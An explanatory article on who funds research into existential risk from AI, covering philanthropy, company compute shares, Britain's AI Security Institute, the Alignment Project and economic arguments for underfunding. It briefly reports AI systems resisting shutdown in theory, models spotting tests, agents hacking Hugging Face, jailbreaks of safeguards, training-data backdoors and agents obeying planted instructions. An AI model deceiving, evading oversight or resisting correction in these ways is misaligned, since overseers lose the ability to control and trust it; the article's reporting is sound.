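# Public funding and party politics of research on existential risk from AI

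## What is existential AI risk research, and who pays for it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Research on it began around 2000 with a handful of people at small institutes. By 2026, teams inside the leading AI companies, government testing centres, university groups and dozens of non-profit organisations were working on it. Private donors and the companies have supplied most of the money. People disagree about whether taxpayers should supply more and whether the research can stay out of party politics.

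### What the researchers do

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the basic worry, which is about AI systems' goals, through arguments that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others developed in the 2000s. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because all of these help it succeed. On this view, intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, so a system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction. Bostrom's example was a machine that is ordered to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. The argument assumes that advanced AI will pursue its goals single-mindedly, and Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously behave that way.

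Some researchers study the risk itself. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a growth model to work out the highest probability of catastrophe a society should accept in return for faster growth.

Others try to reduce the risk through technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure whether they do. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, works on "AI control", meaning methods that keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if its goals are bad.

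Alignment is the part of technical safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In an early theoretical project, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a system that lets its operators press an off button. If the designers set the numerical value of shutdown too low in the system's calculations, the system has reason to block the button, and if they set it too high, the system has reason to provoke people into pressing it. They can try to make the system exactly indifferent to whether it is shut down, but then it gains by taking large gambles and forcing a shutdown whenever a gamble goes badly. Alignment research now attracts much more money. Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, reported a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work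 on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, often run before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested in 2025 whether their new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could not rule this out, so they released the models with additional safeguards. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means evaluations may miss dangerous abilities.

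Policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about the risks from AI. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a research organisation, gives a fair sample of their questions: what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, which AI capabilities experts think would raise biological risks, and why American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

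The case for public money differs between technical and policy research, so an argument for funding one does not automatically apply to the other. A published method for testing or controlling a model is useful to any developer or regulator, whatever laws they favour, and producing it can take a great deal of computing power. Policy research costs mostly salaries, and it often ends in recommendations on which parties disagree. A government that pays for it is buying advice about its own conduct, possibly from people who already want a particular law. The two kinds of research do overlap. For example, GovAI's question about biological risks bears directly on how to design an evaluation.

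The boundary of technical safety research is also unclear. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders struggle to tell it from capability research, the work of making models more powerful, and that honest safety research can advance capability too. Funding safety research may therefore speed up the capability gains that worry the funder.

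### Why people called it "long-term"

For years, people inside and outside the field divided AI's problems into "short-term" issues such as bias and discrimination, which belonged to AI ethics, and "long-term" ones, which belonged to AI safety, a division Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The "long-term" label made sense when the dangerous systems did not exist and nobody expected them soon. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about the pace of progress, put the decisive moment in 2045, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed such forecasts at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Because researchers had no such systems to experiment on, their work was theoretical.

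As of 2026, Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, could arrive within a few years. The head of its AI grantmaking shares that view, with stated uncertainty, and thinks most of the work is worth funding even if transformative AI is further off. Researchers also have real incidents to study. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate a multi-day attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

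The Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker dating from 2017, closed in August 2026, and its parent organisation replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives money in the field. The new name is only a hint of how people now see the subject, because the old fund's managers attributed the decision partly to institutional friction. "Long-term" is still accurate in one sense, since extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, however soon it came.

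### The money up to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. By 2005 it had turned to the dangers of AI, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. These two institutes were nearly the whole field for a decade. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), they spent $1.75 million between them in 2014. Their donors had ties to the people building AI. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

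Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in machine learning then drew in larger donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, which gave much of it to academic researchers. He also joined the backers of OpenAI, which started as a non-profit with an announced $1 billion. AI Impacts put spending in the field at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had an explicit safety programme. Company teams were tiny, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. The estimate counted each company researcher as about $300,000 of spending a year, so a scientist who left a charity for DeepMind raised the total even if they did no more work.

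Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began its AI programme in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. Much of this money was meant to create a field where none existed. In a review of an early grant, to a Future of Life Institute call for research proposals, the foundation said the main purpose was to grow the field and conceded that success was hard to assess. Yearly totals from the period are rough estimates. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* contains one of about $40 million for 2019, covering only the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving by evidence and calculation, and another of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The balance then shifted towards industry. Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left after 2020 to start a rival company, Anthropic. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought in more investment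 than any charity could match, and this paid for the salaries and computing power to attract researchers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

### Who pays now

AI companies mostly fund work on their own models. They pay for in-house teams, tests before release, and the computing power ("compute") that both use. They can access unreleased systems that outsiders cannot. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the companies spend. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

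Philanthropic grants let researchers work independently of the AI companies, and they fund nearly everything a young field needs, including laboratories, training courses and think tanks. The grants vary widely in size. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000 each. Many recipients have several donors. FAR.AI, a technical research non-profit, listed Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

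Critics have pointed out, however, that the donors are few. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small group that includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which accounts for roughly 70 percent of the 2025 grants in Manifund's table. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that AI's new prominence had brought in little money from people newly concerned about the risk, except for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI.

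Governments pay for research grants and testing bodies, chiefly the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in the United States. AI Forge, a programme of the American science agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

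Universities supply professors and doctoral students and tend to publish openly, but much of the money they spend on this subject comes from outside funders. Different types of funders also pool their money. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, is backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, among others.

### How much it adds up to

The fullest current tally, Manifund's table, covers only philanthropy. As of 1 November 2026, its entries sum to about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals include policy work and training as well as technical research, but exclude what companies spend on their own staff and governments spend on their institutes. The totals count some money twice because one funder gives through another.

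The 2026 figure is also partly a forecast. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its grants in this area and whose programme also covers biological defences and AI's effects on young people. Another $200 million is based on a target that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, has since removed from its website. Without those two entries, the total is closer to $1.4 billion. The most reliable part of the figure comes from the largest funder itself, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion that year. Some of the committed money will pay for work in later years.

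Companies could be spending as much again. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing power. Safety took about 6 percent of research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's data note for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half to three quarters of that goes to research and development, safety's 6 percent share would be $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year, before salaries. This rough estimate relies on a single week and on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, which may have little to do with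 extinction. It still suggests that one company's internal safety spending may rival all the philanthropy in the field. For comparison, a group of researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

All of these sums are small compared with total AI investment. Bengio and colleagues describe hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre projects. The $1.85 billion in expected grants is less than 1 percent of even $200 billion, and it would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about seventeen days. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Philanthropy is not catching up. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while Anthropic's compute bill, at its recent rate of quadrupling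 every year, would grow sixteenfold over the same two years.

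## Which governments fund it, and what has the money bought?

Britain runs the best-funded government institute for AI safety. In 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States, Canada, Japan and others have set up similar but smaller bodies, and some governments also pay outside scientists to work on AI safety.

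### What Britain spends

By its own account, the AI Security Institute receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, so its researchers have resources beyond that cash budget. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, allotted the institute £240 million out of £2 billion for a wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, which would have kept the institute at roughly its existing size.

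In October 2026 a new chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI but gives no period for it, although it gives a yearly figure of £10 million for a smaller item, research on AI and jobs. The new money would raise AISI's budget by a little under half if spread evenly over four years, and would nearly triple it if spent in a single year.

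*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the announcement followed security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to act. By the newspaper's conversion, the £120 million is worth $161 million, almost exactly the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, whose head, Geoffrey Irving, had been AISI's chief scientist.

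Most of the AI money in the same Budget has other purposes. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package at more than £700 million. Cyber defence accounts for £154 million of it: £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", and £24 million for hospitals, schools and other public services. Another £60 million will go into British AI companies through a state investment fund.

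The £165 million for biosecurity is harder to classify. Researchers count an AI-assisted pandemic among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and £100 million of it will fund a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. But the laboratory would be just as useful against a natural outbreak, and it will not make any AI system easier to control.

A new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit relates more closely to concerns about loss of control. Koopman says its task is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This is mainly monitoring and emergency response, and only partly research. Together with AISI's £120 million, the unit's funding comes to £160 million, less than a quarter of the package.

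The AI Security Institute's budget also covers more than existential risk. Its work on alignment, control and autonomy (for example, whether a system could copy itself or evade its operators) is directly relevant to existential risk, but the institute also studies cyber attacks, AI's influence on people's views and how society can adapt as AI spreads. The £66 million is therefore an upper limit on what Britain spends on existential risk through the institute each year.

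### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own researchers and also funds outside researchers, mainly through the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its public backers include AISI, two British research funders, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Its corporate backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the rest are philanthropies and investors such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. British taxpayers paid for only part of the fund, and some of the rest came from companies whose models AISI tests, which raises a concern about its independence.

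Researchers at any university, start-up or non-profit in the world could apply, and so could independent teams. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the procedure:

1. Applicants submit an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest. Staff check that they qualify and carry out due diligence.
2. Staff judge the eligible proposals on five criteria. A proposal must be relevant to alignment or control, feasible within its time and budget, and more than a small improvement on existing work. It must also lead to something developers or policymakers can use, and come from a team likely to deliver it.
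3. Each shortlisted team spends four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helps to refine the proposal and its budget.
4. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full application. Each funder in the coalition may also score it by criteria of its own.

The third step is unusual because the fund helps to improve the proposals it will later judge. This makes sense when the aim is to attract mathematicians and economists who have never worked on alignment. Keeping the sponsors off the panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But because funders can use their own criteria, outsiders cannot assume that all the winning projects were chosen by the same standard.

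The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the total. The average grant was about £450,000, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

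These figures show strong interest, but they do not show how much good research lacks funding. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and the published timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions. The 41 shortlisted teams that got no funding are better evidence of unmet demand, because reviewers had already judged their ideas worth developing.

The winning projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of their questions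 is what designers gain by making a system forget things.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will settle on. The new optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could let developers anticipate and steer the result. The project will also examine whether a related change can speed up training and improve performance. It is a good example of the overlap Gan describes between safety and capability research, because a grant to make training more predictable may also help someone build a stronger model.

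The fund pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and gives advances only in exceptional cases. This protects public money, but it suits a university better than a small group with no reserves. Projects last a year by default and end with an evaluation report. The government announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by its projects' findings.

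A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026 but has not opened. The AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A gap between rounds particularly hurts people who left other subjects to work on alignment, since a one-year grant with no successor gives them little reason to stay. According to the UK government, the institute has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on security and misuse, which offered up to £200,000 per project.

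### ARIA's attempt at proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, backs the Alignment Project and has its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want a mathematical proof that covers every case within a defined setting, whereas AISI's testers can only learn how a system behaves in the cases they try.

The design has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a specification of the outcomes that people want to rule out. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that a proposed action satisfies the specification according to the world model. A "gatekeeper" lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof. In an electricity grid, for instance, an AI might propose ways to balance supply and demand, and the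 gatekeeper would block any plan that could overload a line.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Engineers can describe a power grid in equations, but nobody can yet do the same for how a chatbot's advice will affect the person who reads it. The method could therefore work well for bounded industrial tasks but do little about the risks from a general-purpose agent with internet access. ARIA's early grants went largely to mathematicians and computer scientists who are developing languages for writing such models and proofs.

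Safeguarded AI is a small part of ARIA's work. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government promised ARIA at least £1 billion, according to Pinsent Masons, but that money covers research in many fields, not just AI safety.

### What AISI has produced

AISI tests leading models before and after release. The companies give it access voluntarily, and it keeps some of the results confidential, so outsiders see only part of what the money buys. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest public account. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than a tenth of the cyber tasks AISI classed as apprentice level, and by 2025 they completed about half. AISI's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this became harder over time. They needed about ten minutes to find a general method for extracting dangerous biological information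 from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

More recently, the AI Security Institute compared "closed" models, which companies run on their own servers, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Knowing the gap helps a government estimate how long defenders have to prepare, because a company can monitor its closed model and block misuse but cannot do so once people have downloaded the weights. However, the finding concerns cyber attacks and is little evidence of whether an AI system would pursue a harmful goal of its own.

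AISI's tools may stay useful longer than its test results, which go out of date with each new model. Companies, universities and other governments' institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for building and running evaluations. Without such a framework, each group would have to write its own, and their results would be harder to compare.

The institute's staff also publish scientific research. For a study in *Science*, they and their colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with AI models. Training and prompting a model to persuade made more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In 2025, AISI researchers working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger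 in both small language models and ones twenty times larger.

It is harder to say whether this spending has reduced the risk. The most concrete evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response. OpenAI benefits from appearing to cooperate with a government tester, so its account is not neutral, but the repairs are real and people outside the company prompted them. Nobody can show in a comparable way that research on loss of control has prevented anything, because the event it is meant to prevent has not happened.

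Outside observers have mostly asked what AISI can do with its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in 2024 that evaluations would achieve little unless a public body could compel access to models and act on the results. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but thought it was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. A larger research budget would not address either criticism, because both are about the institute's powers.

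### The United States

The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has about $10 million a year. AISI's £66 million, about $89 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used, is almost nine times as much, though Britain has a fifth of America's population.

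Even on that budget, the centre has produced useful work. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent which, combined with another trick, could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The centre also found that agents running on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as those running on the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This comparison concerned security and competition with China as much as safety. The centre has since had changes of leadership and disputes over what it may publish.

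Other federal money goes to universities. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million, partly funded by Coefficient Giving. The NSF asked researchers for systems with safety guarantees that would hold in unfamiliar conditions. This problem is central to alignment, but it matters equally for self-driving cars and medical devices, and many of the projects dealt with machines like these.

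Defence agencies have funded related research for longer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for work on explaining AI decisions and on defending image recognition against deliberately misleading inputs. IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence services, ran a programme to detect hidden triggers in trained models. Armies want weapons and analysis systems that do what their operators expect, so their interests partly overlap with those of alignment researchers. Most of these programmes predate very capable systems that understand when they are being tested, so the overlap does not extend to the danger from such systems.

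The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to the concerns of existential risk researchers. It acknowledged that developers do not understand well how frontier models work, and it called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with the Commerce Department's centre and the NSF as partners. The plan made recommendations but provided no money. AI Forge now supports university research on the same subjects. Seven teams at about $1.5 million each cost more than the Commerce Department's centre does in a year.

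The US government has pledged far more money for using AI in science than for making AI safe. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion, enough to run the Commerce Department's testing centre at its present budget for 500 years. Better AI tools for chemistry or physics may well be worth the money, but they do not make the underlying models safer, so including the $5 billion in a total for "AI research" would hide how little goes to safety.

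### Other governments

Elsewhere the sums are smaller, and the programmes often combine existential risk with other concerns. A dash in the table marks a programme without a clear separate budget.

| Programme | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office contracts for technical help on AI safety | About €9 million | Several years from 2025 | Evaluating general-purpose models for the enforcement of the AI Act, including for loss of control, cyber attacks and biological weapons |
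| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Government testing and academic research on advanced AI risks |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | – | Since 2024 | Evaluation methods, testing guides and international standards |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | From 2026 | Testing, advice to regulators and work with other institutes |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre, which acts as its AI safety institute | S$50 million | From 2022 | Privacy and online trust, with AI safety added in 2024 |
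| China: AI Safety and Development Association | – | Since 2025 | A network of existing institutions for research and international dialogue |

Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, not far below the American centre's budget, although the United States has eight times as many people. The Canadian institute also backs the Alignment Project, so adding the two programmes together would count some money twice. The EU figure covers outside contractors but not the AI Office's staff or EU research grants on trustworthy AI, few of which concern extinction.

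China's spending is the hardest to estimate because there is no headline total, and state universities and laboratories do much of the work within their general budgets. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published tests of whether leading models might deceive people or copy themselves.

Britain's AISI is the only public safety institute that approaches the scale of the large philanthropies, and even its regular budget is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Smaller institutes can get more from their money by sharing the work. Several have tested the same models together in different languages, including Japanese and Malay, because safeguards that developers built mainly in English can fail in other languages.

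## Why might companies and charities spend too little on it?

Economists expect companies to spend too little on anything whose benefits go mostly to people who did not pay for it. Research on existential risk fits this description closely, so companies might underfund it even if every executive took the danger seriously. Unlike companies, donors can choose to care about everyone's losses, but few have both the money and the interest.

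### The market-failure argument

Safety knowledge is largely a public good. If a company publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use the method, whether or not it helped to pay, and one developer's use doesn't limit another's. The company could keep the method secret and sell a safer product, but its rivals' systems would be as dangerous as before, and a catastrophe at a rival would hurt the company too. The benefits also cross borders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how far the idea helps with advanced AI.

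The harm from a catastrophe is an externality, since most of it would fall on people who had no part in building the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an everyday example: when an AI tool creates intimate images of people without their consent, the victims bear much of the harm. In its S-1, the filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. An S-1 exists to inform investors, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic is careless. But investors value the shares by what might happen to the company, and nobody in that market charges the company for harm to anyone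 else.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. To the owners of a company worth $500 billion, a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion is financially no worse than one that costs $1 trillion, because either could bankrupt the company. Lawsuits do not change this, since courts cannot collect money a company does not have, and no courts would exist after an extinction. Executives and shareholders would die in an extinction too, which gives them a personal motive for care, but each of them can also reason that a rival would build the same system anyway.

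Competition penalises companies that slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. Each company counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total.

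Gan takes the main assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three companies and maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts, and the comparisons within the model are more useful. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for the market and the rest to the externality. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a common rule would.

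Real companies behave somewhat like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The volunteers may have been more reckless than a company would be, because they had far less to lose.

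Competition does not always stop firms from being cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms are level with each other and not too far ahead of the safety research, both pause to let it catch up, but if they are too far ahead, they race. Racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so public money can make up for missing research without ending the race.

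### A worked example

Suppose a research project costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. These numbers are invented. On average the project saves the world $100 trillion divided by 100,000, or $1 billion, which is twenty times its cost. Whether anyone pays for it depends on how much of that $1 billion they would receive.

| Who decides | Share of the harm | Expected gain | Worth paying $50 million alone? |
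|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |
| A company worth $500 billion | 0.5% | $5 million | No |
| A smaller country | 3% | $30 million | No |
| A large country | 25% | $250 million | Yes |

The hypothetical company could easily afford the $50 million project. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and $50 million is less than 0.05% of that. The hypothetical company declines because the project would protect only $5 million of its own value.

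A country that bears a quarter of the harm will pay for a project alone only if the total benefit is at least four times the cost. For a smaller country that bears about 3% of the harm, the benefit must be about 33 times the cost, and for a company that bears 0.5%, 200 times. A project worth three times its cost would be a good use of the world's money, yet none of them would fund it alone.

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others pay for. If the large country funds the project, it comes out $200 million ahead, and everyone else receives $750 million of protection for free. If there are two such countries, each has a reason to wait for the other. Two smaller countries that bear 3 percent each could pool their money. Each would pay $25 million and gain $30 million, and neither could drop out without ending the project. With three, each could hope that the other two would go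 ahead without it. Governments can sometimes overcome this problem, as in the Alignment Project, which combines money from Britain, Canada and Australia.

The shares in the example roughly match Britain's and the United States' shares of the world economy. By this reasoning the United States should pay for the research and Britain should wait, but Britain's AI Security Institute has a far larger budget than the American testing centre. Governments evidently want other things from the spending, such as their own expertise and influence over international rules. British ministers may also think the research works better than the example assumes. If the same project cut the risk by one in 50,000, a country bearing 3 percent of the harm would gain $60 million and should pay for it alone. Free-riding is a good reason to expect too little spending in total, but it is not a reliable way to predict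 which country will spend.

Paying for research is also easier for a government than slowing its own industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think others will not follow. Funding research does not require slowing development, so a government can do it without letting a rival country take the lead.

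### What companies pay for anyway

Companies do fund safety work, partly because unreliable products sell badly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage the agencies' reputations, so they will pay the developer more for a safer model or train the model further themselves. Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, the opposite of what happens in Gan's race. The developer may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit. Tsoy considers only minor errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

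Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, think markets can do more, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They want insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks to turn AI risk into a financial cost. Rising insurance premiums, for example, have led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs. This works when someone can put a price on the loss and a party to the contract bears it. Their formula values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it.

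*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures. This could work for a disaster large enough to bankrupt an AI company but small enough for insurers to cover. Insurance cannot put a price on the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

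The commercial value of safety research depends largely on whether customers would notice the problem it solves. Customers notice when a model invents facts, leaks their data or deletes the wrong files, so companies have good reason to work on reliability, security and the supervision of AI agents. Companies gain much less from a theory of how to align systems far more capable than any on sale, or from a test that might delay their own launch. Interpretability research falls in between, because it can help engineers fix today's product and might one day reveal a model's hidden goal. But a company interested only in sales would stop the research once its product worked.

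*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research by their importance and by how much an extra $10 million over two years would achieve. The specialists rated eight areas as highly important but too hard for that sum. Companies have an obvious reason to fund some of these, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, since the weights are their most valuable property. The return on others is less certain, such as working out a model's internal reasoning or drawing out knowledge stored in it. *Expert Survey* also describes independent tests for dangerous capabilities as underfunded relative to the risk. The evidence is thin, because only three to nine people rated each of the top areas, and researchers have an interest in more funding for their own field.

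How companies divide their computing power is another clue to what they value. In one week in July, safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, EconoTimes reported. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want every company to publish audited figures of this kind. Their sample disclosure for an imaginary company gives 64 percent of compute to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to research on anything other than capability, and another 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, which are filters against misuse. These filters protect the product now on sale, so counting them as safety research would exaggerate what the company spends on less profitable questions.

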